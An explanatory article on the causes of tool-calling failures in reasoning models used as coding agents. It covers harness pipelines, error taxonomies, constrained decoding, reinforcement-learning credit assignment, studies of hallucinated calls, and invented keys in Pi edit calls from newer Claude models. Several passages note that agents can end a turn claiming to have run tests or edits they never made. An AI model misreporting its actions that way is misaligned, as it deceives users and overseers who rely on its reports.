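# Causes of tool-calling failures in reasoning language models used as software agents

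## How a tool call is made and where it can fail

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work such as reading a codebase, changing files and running tests. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the call and returns the result. Pi, OpenHands, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are all harnesses. Most of the models used in them are now reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act.

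In recurring tool-call failures, models supply arguments that a tool does not have, name files or tools that do not exist, break the required format, and sometimes report calls they never made. More capable models do not reliably avoid these errors. The blog post *Better Models* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 add invented fields to calls of Pi's edit tool, while older Claude models did not. Developers and researchers disagree about the causes. These are hard to identify partly because a call passes through several pieces of software on its way from the model to the file and back, and similar symptoms can arise at different points.

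### One file edit from request to result

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a shopping-cart total that ignores the quantity of each item. The agent has a tool, here simply named `edit`, that replaces one exact string in a file. The harness describes it with a tool schema, which states the tool's name, its permitted arguments and their types:

```json
{
  "name": "edit",
  "description": "Replace one exact string in a file",
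  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {"type": "string"},
      "old_text": {"type": "string"},
      "new_text": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["path", "old_text", "new_text"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the Codex harness then sends the model's server a set of instructions, the list of tool schemas, and an input list with the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls and their results. It resends this history with every request, so the prompt grows with each call. Once the prompt passes a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter, compacted version. If compaction drops an exact file path, the model may later have to guess it. The tool list can also be faulty, because agents often draw tools from several servers through the Model Context Protocol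 (MCP), a standard for connecting external tools, and two servers may offer tools with the same name. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which such a clash froze OpenAI's software kit for building agents.

The serving stack, the software that runs the model, combines the schemas, messages and earlier calls into one long text, then converts that text into tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text in the model's vocabulary. A chat template determines how the parts are arranged, and if the template is wrong, the model receives the conversation in a format it wasn't trained on.

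The model now writes its reasoning and then a call. In the form in which OpenAI's server returns calls to Codex, the edit would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "edit",
  "arguments": "{\"path\":\"src/cart.py\",\"old_text\":\"total += price\",\"new_text\":\"total += price * quantity\"}",
  "call_id": "call_17"
}
```

The server produced these lines by converting the model's output, a stream of tokens in the format its developers had trained it on, with marker tokens around the call. Anthropic has not published its format. *Better Models* reconstructs it from leaked fragments as a set of XML-like tags, in which a plain string stands directly between two tags and a list of objects appears as JSON text, though the details are uncertain. JSON is harder to write because the model has to escape every quotation mark and line break inside a string, so it has many chances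 to make a mistake in a long edit to source code.

Most of the errors that developers call bad tool calls originate here. The model may pick the wrong tool, such as one that rewrites the whole file when a one-line edit would do. It may make a hallucinated call, which names something absent from the agent's environment, such as a tool called `replace_line` that was not offered or a file `src/basket.py` that is not in the repository. It may make a malformed call, which violates the tool's schema by adding an unknown field, leaving out `new_text`, or sending a number where a string is required. A well-formed call can also be wrong, for example because `old_text` quotes a line from a different function.

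A parser then has to find the call in the model's output. The *Tool Calling* documentation for vLLM, an open-source server for language models, lists separate parsers for model families including Mistral, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, because each family formats calls differently. The operator picks the parser when starting the server. In vLLM's skeleton for a new parser, output without a recognised call is returned as ordinary text with an empty list of calls. A harness that receives this cannot distinguish a reply that contained no call from one whose call the parser missed. Codex treats a message without a tool call as the end of its turn, so in a loop like that, a missed call stops the work early.

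Next the harness checks the call against the schema. If the arguments do not fit, the harness can return an error message, and the model usually tries again. The harness can instead correct the call without telling the model, which is called silent repair. *Better Models* examined Claude Code's minified client and found that it accepts alternative names for some arguments and discards unknown arguments.

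Only executing the call shows whether `src/cart.py` exists and contains the quoted line. The call can also fail for reasons outside the model, such as a timeout or a missing permission. Zhou and colleagues replaced the result of a model's first call with errors of this sort, and accuracy fell by roughly 30%. Their tasks were single requests and most of their 21 models were small, so the result is weak evidence for the size of the effect in a current coding agent. Larger models have also struggled to recover from errors. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models recovered from an error on four tool-use benchmarks, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model of 2024, did so between 17% and 54% of the time.

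The harness appends the result to the history under the same call identifier and queries the model again. The model can misread the result, for instance by taking a warning for a success. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of a call, such as Bolin's example of an announcement that the agent has added a file. Bolin describes no step in which the harness compares this message with the calls it executed, so a model can end its turn by claiming to have run tests that it never ran, even though the history would show that the claim is false.

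### A taxonomy and its gaps

Huang and colleagues sort tool-calling errors into five classes: tool selection, tool hallucination, parameter key, parameter value and environment. These classes apply to the edit above as follows.

| Error in the edit | Class in Huang and colleagues | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the whole file instead of using `edit` | Tool selection | A reader of the change |
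| Calls `replace_line`, which is not on offer | Tool hallucination | Check of the tool's name |
| Adds `line_number`, or omits `new_text` | Parameter key | Check against the schema |
| Sends a number as `path` | Parameter value | Check against the schema |
| Names `src/basket.py`, which does not exist | Parameter value | Execution |
| Quotes a line from the wrong function | Parameter value | Tests, or a reader of the change |
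| Lacks permission to write the file | Environment | The error message |
| Takes a failed edit for a success | None | Later steps, if anything |
| Reports an edit that never took place | None | The record of calls |

Other researchers classify these errors differently. *ToolScan* (2024), which has seven error types, counts a missing required argument as a wrong value, whereas Huang and colleagues count it as a wrong key, so their rates of "wrong values" are not comparable. *ToolScan* also has a type for making too few calls to finish the task. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (2025) has a class that the table lacks, for errors in processing a tool's output, including output that exceeds the model's token limit.

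*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) classifies errors by where a defence could detect them. Looking up the tool's name in the list of tools catches invented tools, and comparing the call with the tool's schema catches invented arguments and wrong types. Neither check catches a call that names one tool but supplies arguments meant for another, if those arguments happen to satisfy the named tool's schema. Such a call is identical to one that could have been intended.

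None of these four schemes has a class for false reports of calls, perhaps because such a report is a statement to the user, not a call. The boundaries between classes are also partly subjective. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) collected more than sixty named error categories from 27 papers, merged them into six clusters, and conceded that another team might have grouped them differently.

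Huang and colleagues' taxonomy also makes the fewest distinctions within the class of error that matters most for coding agents, wrong parameter values. They built their classes on benchmarks covering 203 ordinary web and software interfaces, each with its own named parameters. A coding agent does much of its work through a single shell tool, and Codex's version takes a command, a working directory and a timeout. A missing file, a nonexistent module and an invented command-line option would all appear inside the command argument, so they would all count as wrong parameter values.

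### Constrained decoding

A language model produces a tool call one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Without constraints, it can pick any of them, including a comma or brace that makes the call malformed. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every token that would violate a given grammar or schema. Some providers offer it as a "strict" mode.

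OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) sets out the procedure. The server converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid. After every token it works out which tokens could legally come next and masks the rest. If p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, and M is the set of legal tokens at that step, the server samples from

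p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), with the sum over all u in M, if v is in M,

p′(v) = 0 otherwise.

After closing the string for `new_text` in the edit, an unconstrained model can write the closing brace, or a comma and another field. The schema allows three fields and the call has used all three, so constrained decoding permits only the closing brace, apart from white space. It sets the probability of a fourth field to zero, however high the probability the model originally assigned to it.

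The schema, however, requires only that the value of `path` be a string, so the grammar allows almost anything inside the quotation marks. The mask permits both `src/cart.py` and `src/basket.py`, and the model has to choose between them. A developer can list the permitted values, as OpenAI's example does with the column names of a database table. This rules out values that do not exist, but it does not determine which of the existing ones is right. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that an exact mask guarantees that a completed string belongs to the grammar, but not that the model will finish the string or that its content is correct. According to vLLM's documentation, users are guaranteed a "validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one."

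Wrong values are also common. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) analyzes errors from a range of models and finds that most consistently produce wrong values and wrong types. For watt-tool-70B, 91.2% of calls were fully correct and 4.1% had a wrong value, which is nearly half of its errors. Syntax errors made up 1.1%.

Masking can also remove options that the model needs. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a grammar listing only tool names rules out the answer "no tool", which is sometimes correct. Including that answer may not solve the problem. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), the list of legal outputs had an entry for choosing nothing. The constraint raised correct tool selection by Qwen2.5-7B from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark, but it lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's score on another benchmark's reliability measure from 83.6% to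 60.9%, probably because it pushed the model towards naming a tool when none was suitable. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Li, Zhang and Lv required the final answer to follow a JSON schema while tools were available. The resulting mask blocked the tokens with which several models begin a tool call, so those models stopped using tools but still produced well-formed answers.

Many harnesses run without the guarantee. With vLLM's automatic tool choice, the server constrains arguments only if at least one tool sets `strict` to true; otherwise it extracts calls from free text. In the definition Bolin shows, Codex's shell tool sets `strict` to false. *Better Models* reports that Claude Code does not use strict mode either, and suggests that the reason is Anthropic's limits on the complexity of strict schemas.

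In Iyer's measurements, ten models called nonexistent tools 34 times when they wrote raw JSON and 3 times through an interface meant to enforce schemas. The difference is large, but the counts can't be used as everyday rates because the prompts were written to provoke errors. An exact mask over tool names would have made the three remaining calls impossible. They came from two of the weakest models, and the interface probably did not fully mask those models' output.

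### Outcome reward and shared credit

Without a mask, the format of a call depends on what the model learned. A model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further for particular uses, which is called post-training. For agents, post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. A complete attempt, including all its calls and results, is called a rollout. An outcome reward depends only on the rollout's end result. For example, a coding rollout might earn 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they fail, with no separate score for individual calls.

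A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) applied to mathematical reasoning. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each rollout with the others in its group. Rollout i, with reward rᵢ, receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of group) / standard deviation of group.

If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

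Every token the model writes in a rollout normally shares that rollout's advantage. Training masks out the tool results because the model did not write them, as *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. That paper also leaves the standard deviation out of the advantage and uses only the difference from the mean, but the model's tokens still share one advantage per rollout.

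*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a variant of GRPO for long interactions that counts a rollout's reward once for each of its turns before taking the mean. Suppose one rollout succeeds in two turns, with a reward of 1, and another fails after eight, with a reward of 0. Plain GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. In the variant, the mean drops to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 0.4, so each token of the success gets +2 and each token of the failure gets −0.5. Within a rollout, a careless call and a careful one still receive the same advantage.

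*TACO* (2026) describes the consequence by splitting a rollout into the reasoning before a tool call, the call, and the reasoning after it. Training reinforces the call whenever the final answer is correct, whether or not the call contributed. It also discourages sound early reasoning whenever a later call makes the answer wrong. Deciding which steps deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and GRPO with an outcome reward handles it only by averaging over many rollouts. Training therefore discourages errors that lower the success rate, because they appear more often in failed rollouts, but not errors that leave it unchanged.

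Some methods assign credit more finely. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, which scores each reasoning step and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. *TACO* adds a reward for each call. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* restarts rollouts from the boundaries of a chosen segment, compares their success rates, and gives extra credit to that segment alone if it raised the success rate.

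### Candidate explanations

Six explanations for bad tool calls are in circulation, and they place the fault at different points in this process.

- Training tolerates errors: *Better Models* proposes that the harness in the training environment repairs or ignores malformed calls, so that the model earns full reward for them.
- The reward is short-term or badly specified: training pays for the immediate scored result and ignores later costs, so the model learns whatever calls raise the score.
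- The model has adapted to one tool interface: in the other hypothesis of *Better Models*, long practice with one harness leads the model to carry the shape of that harness's tools over to tools with different schemas.
- Reinforcement learning is unstable: a run of bad updates destroys a call format that the model had already mastered.
- Reasoning itself is at fault: training a model to reason at length, or letting it do so before it acts, makes invented calls more likely.
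- The serving software is at fault: the model never gets a proper prompt or the parser mishandles its output, as when a missing template setting in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* left the model Kimi K2 continuing the conversation in plain text where it should have called a tool.

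## How often coding agents call things that do not exist

Coding agents regularly try to open files, import modules and use functions that do not exist. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 120,801 calls in 4,398 rollouts and confirmed that 9,595 of them, about 8%, were hallucinated. At least one hallucinated call occurred in 46.6% of failed rollouts and 32.3% of successful ones. Many agents therefore succeed despite such calls, and it is harder to establish whether the calls cause failures.

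### What the study counted

The rollouts come from a public collection of 80,036 attempts to resolve GitHub issues in Python projects, described in *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, a 2024 blog post by the cloud company Nebius. All the attempts used SWE-agent, an open-source harness with its own commands for searching and editing files. Various open-weight models made the attempts. In the later rounds, these were mostly Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, fine-tuned on earlier rollouts. Neither is a reasoning model, so the figures describe an older generation of agents. Shan and colleagues kept at most one failed and one successful rollout per issue, which left 3,560 failures and 838 successes.

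Every call takes certain things for granted. The command `python reproduce.py`, run in the folder `/repo`, assumes that `/repo/reproduce.py` exists. The paper writes φ(a) for the set of assumptions behind an action a. It writes ψ(p, s) for a check of whether assumption p holds in state s, which covers the files, packages and harness just before the action. The action counts as hallucinated if the set

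H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

has any members. This definition also covers calls whose arguments do not fit the tool's schema. And it takes no account of what the agent believed: an agent that imports a package just to find out whether it is installed makes the same call as one that is sure of it.

The researchers used fixed rules to search for execution failures and collected the editor commands that SWE-agent had rejected. Two of them compared each candidate with the state of the workspace before the call, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 4,715 calls among the execution failures and 4,880 among the rejected editor commands.

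| What the call wrongly assumed | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A path given to the editor exists | 3,469 | 36.2% |
| A Python module or package is available | 2,346 | 24.5% |
| A function, class or attribute exists | 1,677 | 17.5% |
| The tool accepts these arguments | 1,220 | 12.7% |
| A file or folder used in a command exists | 688 | 7.2% |
| The editor has a file open, or the file has that line | 191 | 2.0% |
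| A dependency or runtime has the right version | 4 | 0.04% |

Missing paths and missing Python names make up 85% of the total. The 1,220 calls with unacceptable arguments came from only 101 rollouts, an average of about twelve each, and all but 14 of these calls were in rollouts that failed.

The search started from error messages, so it missed false assumptions that produced none. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes a rollout in which GPT-5 tried to change into a project's repository. The command silently failed, and the agent took the empty output for success and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came 21 steps later, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

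### The cost of recovery

Shan and colleagues traced what happened after hallucinated calls in the 1,931 rollouts that contained them. They define an episode as starting with such a call and ending when the agent successfully runs the command it intended, with a correct reference to the target. They analyzed 1,606 episodes, all from commands with an identifiable target. They excluded rejected editor commands, about half of all hallucinated calls, because agents rarely run the same editor command again after an error.

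Agents recovered in 1,120 episodes, using a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. The recoveries used 39.3 million tokens in total, a mean of about 35,000 per episode, so some used far more than the median.

In the remaining 30.3% of episodes, according to the paper, agents never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 steps and eventually failed the task. Elsewhere the paper describes these episodes as never reaching a *successful* retry, which would include failed retries. Not all of the 18 steps were caused by the error, since an agent that abandons a broken test script may still be working on the repair itself. Failure was also likely from the start, since the study's percentages imply that about 86% of all rollouts with a hallucinated call failed.

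### Weak grounding and a check before execution

Shan and colleagues propose weak grounding as the explanation, meaning that agents act on assumptions about the workspace without checking them. In one of their examples, an agent imports `env` from a module that exports only `Env`. In another, it imports `textual.src` when the folder is `src/textual`. Both imports are nearly correct, made by an agent that knows roughly what the project contains and guesses the details.

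This explanation is incomplete because it nearly restates the definition and doesn't explain why the agent guesses when it could list the folder. The agent may have learned to guess in training. Nebius found that models trained on unfiltered rollouts copy the mistakes in them, so it removed rollouts in which the agent misjudged its place in the directory tree or edited the wrong files. Many of the agents in the collection had learned from earlier rollouts of the same kind, so some of their wrong paths may come from habits they learned there. Neither source tests this.

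Weak grounding does suggest a remedy, which is to check the assumptions before the call runs. StateMirror, the tool that gives the paper its name, does this in four steps:

1. It converts the call into a common form. If the call runs a Python script, it reads the script as well.
2. It parses the code and lists the assumptions that it can identify without running anything. From `from dvc import DVC` it derives two: that `dvc` can be imported, and that it contains `DVC`.
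3. It tests each assumption with read-only checks of the files, installed packages and tool definitions. In this example `dvc` exists but does not contain `DVC`.
4. It warns the agent of the exact mismatch.

When StateMirror cannot determine whether an assumption holds, it allows the call. It runs without a language model, so it uses no tokens, and its median delay is 1.5 milliseconds.

The researchers tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed rollouts by four agents. All of the actions had shown signs of failure, and annotators had marked 1,401 as hallucinated. StateMirror's warnings were correct 94.0% of the time (its precision), and it caught 72.2% of the hallucinated calls (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.817, while the best of three language models that judged the same actions reached 0.604. F1 is a poor measure here because more than half of the actions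 were hallucinated, so a program that flagged every action would score about 0.72, higher than all three models. Precision is more informative, and the best model's was 77.1%. On hallucinated calls from successful rollouts, StateMirror's recall fell to 53.2%, mainly because more of those calls depended on attributes or temporary files that exist only while a program is running.

When agents received a warning but no error message from execution, they replaced the faulty call with one that cleared the mismatch in 95 of 100 cases. This suggests that they lacked information about the workspace rather than the ability to write the right call.

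### Whether hallucinated calls cause failure

Failed rollouts have more opportunities to go wrong because they are longer. In the sample of Shan and colleagues, failures average 30 calls and successes 16. The gap is narrower per call, with 8.2% of calls hallucinated in failures and 6.2% in successes. Part of the remaining difference comes from a few rollouts that repeatedly sent unacceptable arguments. Without schema and editor-state errors, the rates are 6.9% and 5.9%.

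Task difficulty could account for some or all of what is left. A hard issue in a large project gives an agent more reason to guess and more ways to fail, even if the guesses do no harm. The paper reports that the trend also holds among issues with both a failed and a successful rollout, which removes differences between issues. But several models produced the collection, and a weaker one may both guess more and fail more on the same issue.

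Task difficulty can even reverse an association of this kind. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 rollouts by 19 agents on the same 500 coding tasks. For every agent, failed rollouts were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful rollouts were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. Long rollouts had looked like a sign of failure because hard tasks take more steps. The study did not report hallucinated calls, but comparing them without accounting for difficulty could produce the same distortion.

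An experiment by Shan and colleagues provides better evidence. They took 79 rollouts by Qwen3.8, a 2026 model, in which StateMirror had flagged a call. They replayed each rollout up to that point, then let the agent continue with StateMirror blocking such calls. Compared with the original rollouts, average time fell by 15.8%, tokens by 11.8% and steps by 6.0%. The number of solved tasks stayed at 48 of 79. In this sample, executing the hallucinated calls wasted resources without visibly affecting success.

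With 79 tasks, the experiment could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points. It also replaced an error message after execution with a warning beforehand, which gave the agent much the same information slightly sooner. The result therefore provides little evidence about an agent that guesses wrong and gets no sign of the mistake, like the one that built its website in the wrong folder.

### Other benchmarks and newer models

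Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, examined how call errors relate to success on 108 tasks across 32 applications, from email to server management. Their harness returned each error to the model so it could try again. For most models, runs with call errors succeeded less often than those without, and the gap was largest for GPT-5. Across models, however, success did not correlate significantly with the frequency of errors during execution. They suggest that error messages may help a model learn how a tool works. They considered calls to nonexistent tools more likely to hurt performance, and found that the leading models made few of them.

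The two findings are compatible. A model tends to make more errors on tasks it is more likely to fail, but a strong model that experiments freely can make as many errors as a weak one and still complete the task. The comparison within each model pools easy and hard tasks, so it cannot separate the effect of errors from the effect of difficulty. Scores on the benchmark have since risen from 38.6% for the best model in the paper to a self-reported 59.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to the score aggregator LLM Stats. The higher score does not show whether errors are still associated with failure.

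Newer results on coding agents put more weight on how an agent responds to an error. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 rollouts by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successes (74%) and failures (72%), and 71% of the successes had recovered from at least one error. But before the point at which recovery became impossible, agents acted on at least one error signal in 92% of successes and only 37% of failures. The method accounts for part of this contrast, because the annotators identified that point in hindsight as the step after which they saw no successful correction.

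The same study attributes 30.7% of the errors that caused failures to false premises, meaning unverified assumptions about the task or the environment. This was the largest category, and it is broader than hallucinated calls. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to run a command with `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, but `sudo` was not installed. This was a hallucinated call by the definition in *StateMirror*, but the call itself did no damage. The agent then took the message "sudo: not found" as proof that it lacked permission, and set up the requested folder in the wrong place.

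Hallucinated calls may also have become rarer since 2024. Shan and colleagues ran StateMirror alongside a live agent on 385 tasks. StateMirror issued 50 warnings in 3,829 actions, or 1.3%, and immediate execution failures confirmed 46 of them. If its recall was the same as measured earlier, the true rate would be around 2%, compared with 8% in the older rollouts. However, the newer tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which draws on 12 open-source projects, such as Django and Matplotlib, that a model has probably seen often in training. In the older sample, the failed rollouts alone covered 1,274 repositories.

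The evidence for the newest models comes from outside software work. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists? (2026)* reports results on planning tasks in which a model controls an agent by writing code. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed 48 of 105 episodes that contained an execution error, such as malformed code or a rejected call, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 16 of 28. In one task, Opus 5.5 failed in its first two rounds before taking any action, but reached the full score in the seventh.

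## Newer Claude models and the Pi edit tool

A coding agent can write the right change and still break the schema of the tool that should apply it. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who works on Pi, described a case of this in *Better Models* (4 July 2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented keys to calls of Pi's edit tool, which Pi then rejected, while older Claude models did not. The models that fail are the stronger ones, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. Ronacher suspects their training.

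### Valid and invalid calls

Pi's edit tool takes a file path and an array named `edits`. Each entry in the array is an object with two keys, `oldText` for the string to find and `newText` for its replacement, so one call can make several changes to a file. The shopping-cart correction would look like this:

```json
{
  "path": "src/cart.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "total += price",
      "newText": "total += price * quantity"
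    }
  ]
}
```

In the failing calls, an entry had extra keys after `newText`. Here is the same edit with one of the keys that Ronacher found:

```json
{
  "path": "src/cart.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "total += price",
      "newText": "total += price * quantity",
      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

In the invalid calls he inspected, `oldText` and `newText` were correct to the byte. If Pi had ignored the extra keys, the edits would have worked.

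Ronacher lists sixteen invented keys. `unique`, `requireUnique`, `matchCase` and `forceMatchCount` look like options an edit tool might have for controlling how it matches the old text. `oldText2` and `newText2` look like fields for another replacement, and both were empty strings in his example. `in_file` has the same purpose as `path`. But `children`, `notes` and `cost` have no obvious connection with editing. Pi's own wording may have suggested some of the names. The source code quoted in *How to Build a Harness* includes an instruction to the model that `oldText` "Must be unique in the file", which is close to `requireUnique`.

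Pi had adopted the nested array to prevent invalid calls. Its edit tool used to accept either a single replacement or a list, and models mixed the two forms. According to the release notes for Pi 0.63.2, this caused repeated invalid calls and retries, so the developers made `edits` the only permitted form. The notes do not name the models responsible. Version 0.64.0, which Pi's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 29 March 2026, added a step that converts arguments before the schema check. According to the notes for that version, the edit tool uses this step to support sessions recorded with the old single-edit schema. A new call in that flatter form would probably pass too, so it would not be among the errors Ronacher collected.

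### What triggered the errors

Ronacher could not reproduce the problem by asking for an edit in a new session. It appeared only in some of the longer sessions in which the model had read files and diagnosed a fault before composing a multi-line edit. He needed transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis, to reproduce it. When he continued Baudis's session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. Removing the thinking blocks, which contain the model's reasoning from earlier turns, halved the failure rate. He saw no failures with strict mode on.

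*Better Models* does not give the number of runs, which matters most for the result on thinking blocks. An experimenter needs about 200 continuations with the blocks and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller experiment could easily produce an apparent halving by chance. The result for strict mode needs far fewer runs. If the true failure rate were still 20%, twenty clean runs in a row would have a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The strict-mode result is also what one would expect from a server that blocks forbidden keys during generation.

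The 20% figure also does not give the chance of an error in a single entry. If each entry independently had probability q of gaining an invented key, a call with k entries would fail with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If q is 5% and a call has four entries, the chance of rejection is 19%. A small chance of error at the end of each object can therefore cause frequent rejections in a tool that encourages several edits per call.

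The effect of the thinking blocks, if real, has several possible causes. Removing them shortens the conversation, deletes the model's plans for the edit, and may make the history less like the sessions used in training. Deleting the same amount of other text instead, such as old file contents, would show whether length alone causes the effect.

The comparison with older models is also incomplete. Ronacher reports that none of them made the error, but not how often he ran each one or whether each continued Baudis's session. If they continued it through Pi, they may have received a slightly different history. *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026), Releasebot's collection of notes from Pi's developer, records that before October 2026 Pi converted a previous model's thinking into plain text when the user switched models. That conversion might have reduced the errors, as deleting the thinking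 blocks did. It probably doesn't explain their complete absence, because Opus 4.8 still failed about 10% of the time with the blocks removed.

Ronacher left out Fable, another Anthropic model, because he worried that Anthropic's safety classifiers might silently redirect his requests to Opus. One commenter on the post estimated that Fable failed on one in five or six edits in a different harness built on Pi's code, but gave no logs. The July results also do not cover Opus 5.5, which became Pi's default Anthropic model in November.

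### How a forgiving harness could teach the error

To explain the failures, Ronacher proposes that Anthropic trained its older models on a range of tools without targeting a particular product, whereas post-training for the newer models includes Claude Code or something very like it. A model trained this way learns which calls succeed in that harness and which mistakes have no consequences there.

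He supports this with Claude Code's minified client, which corrects many kinds of mistake:

- It accepts several names for the same argument of its edit tool. The schema asks for `old_string`, but `old_str` also works, and `path` can replace `file_path`.
- It converts some values of the wrong type.
- It repairs broken Unicode escapes, the codes that represent special characters inside JSON strings.
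- It discards keys that the schema does not contain.
- It searches the model's visible text for stray call markup and asks the model to try again.

Except for the last, most of these are silent repairs. If the training environment also makes them, a rollout with an invented key can finish the task and earn the same reward as a rollout without one.

At the same time, the model gets a lot of practice with Claude Code's own edit tool, which has a flat schema with a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional flag called `replace_all`. Ronacher suggests that training has made the newest models likely to include one more optional field in an edit. Training gave them no name for this field in Pi's schema, so they generate a plausible one each time. This would explain why he found many different keys rather than one consistent mistake.

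After the model closes the `newText` string, which may be several hundred tokens long, it faces the critical choice between writing a closing brace and writing a comma followed by another key. If Ronacher's reconstruction of Claude's call format is right, the model doesn't face this choice in Claude Code, because it doesn't write a flat tool's string arguments as JSON.

Ronacher saw the invalid calls and the repairs in the client. He inferred that Claude Code played a role in training, that the same repairs were made there, and that the model developed the habit as a result. However, Anthropic could train with Claude Code's tools but check the calls more strictly. The errors may also have led to the repairs, since developers often add a repair because a model keeps making a mistake. Pi's developers did this in version 0.84.2. According to the release notes, some edit calls had failed because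 the model sent a single object where the schema required an array, so the developers made Pi accept the object.

The reward argument can explain why an existing error survives, but not why newer models make it more often. If invented keys never affect success, training pushes the model neither towards them nor away from them. Ronacher's explanation for the increase therefore depends on the models having learned to expect an extra field.

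A stricter training harness might not help much either, because a rejected call may barely reduce the reward if the model usually recovers on its next attempt. Suppose 60% of rollouts succeed, and a rejected call ruins one in twenty of those that would otherwise have succeeded. Rollouts with an invented key would then succeed 57% of the time, so training would discourage the error only slightly. Arctic-SWE offers a controlled test of training with repaired calls.

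The idea of a learned expectation fits only some of the evidence. `requireUnique` resembles `replace_all`, since both concern text that occurs more than once. But Ronacher's list contains neither `replace_all` nor any other name from Claude Code's schema, and the models used Pi's names and nesting correctly until the end of the object. Keys such as `cost` and `children` do not look like edit options.

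The timing also makes it harder to attribute the problem to training around Claude Code. Claude Code came out in February 2025, yet Ronacher recalls that Opus 4.5, released late that year, adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar edit tools. If the training is the cause, Anthropic must have increased or changed it after Opus 4.5. Anthropic may well have done so, but the client contains no evidence of it.

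Anthropic staff have described how the company uses the edit tool, but have not confirmed that models are trained with it. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked Cat Wu how closely her team worked with the people who train the models. She described frequent meetings about what the next models should be able to do, but did not mention training them in Claude Code. She also said that Claude Code keeps a separate edit tool mainly so that it can recognise a file change and ask the user to approve it. She thought Anthropic could probably remove the tool for people who let the agent work without such approvals. That is slightly surprising if training has made the tool's schema so influential, although a tool the product hardly needs can still appear in millions of training calls.

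Two experimental tools could show whether unfamiliar names or the difficulty of writing JSON causes the failures. One would be flat, like Claude Code's, but use Pi's names. The other would use Pi's nested array with Claude Code's names. The flat tool should still fail if the names are the problem, and the nested tool should still fail if the long JSON strings are. Other experiments test the wider claim about adaptation by training agents on one harness or several.

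### Other explanations

Several other explanations could produce some of the same results. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence from the Pi case |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a forgiving harness with a flat edit tool | Claude also adds keys in Claude Code, which discards them | Ronacher does not report a count |
| General loss of schema-following | Errors with many tools, including in short sessions | Short sessions had no errors; he reports only on the edit tool |
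| Particular transcripts | Errors cluster in certain sessions, and older models fail there too | They did cluster, but he saw no errors from older models |
| Incomplete schema in the prompt | Errors become rarer once the schema forbids extra keys | A later Pi fix makes this possible |
| Deliberate lock-in | Errors mainly in competing harnesses, with no easy cure | Anthropic's strict mode removed them |

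The prediction about Claude Code is the easiest to test. Willison reads Claude Code's prompts with a proxy, a program that records the traffic between the harness and Anthropic's server. The same method would show the model's calls before Claude Code repairs them. If many of those calls contained invented keys, that would support the forgiving-harness explanation. If none did, that explanation would be weaker, and Pi's unfamiliar schema would be the more likely cause.

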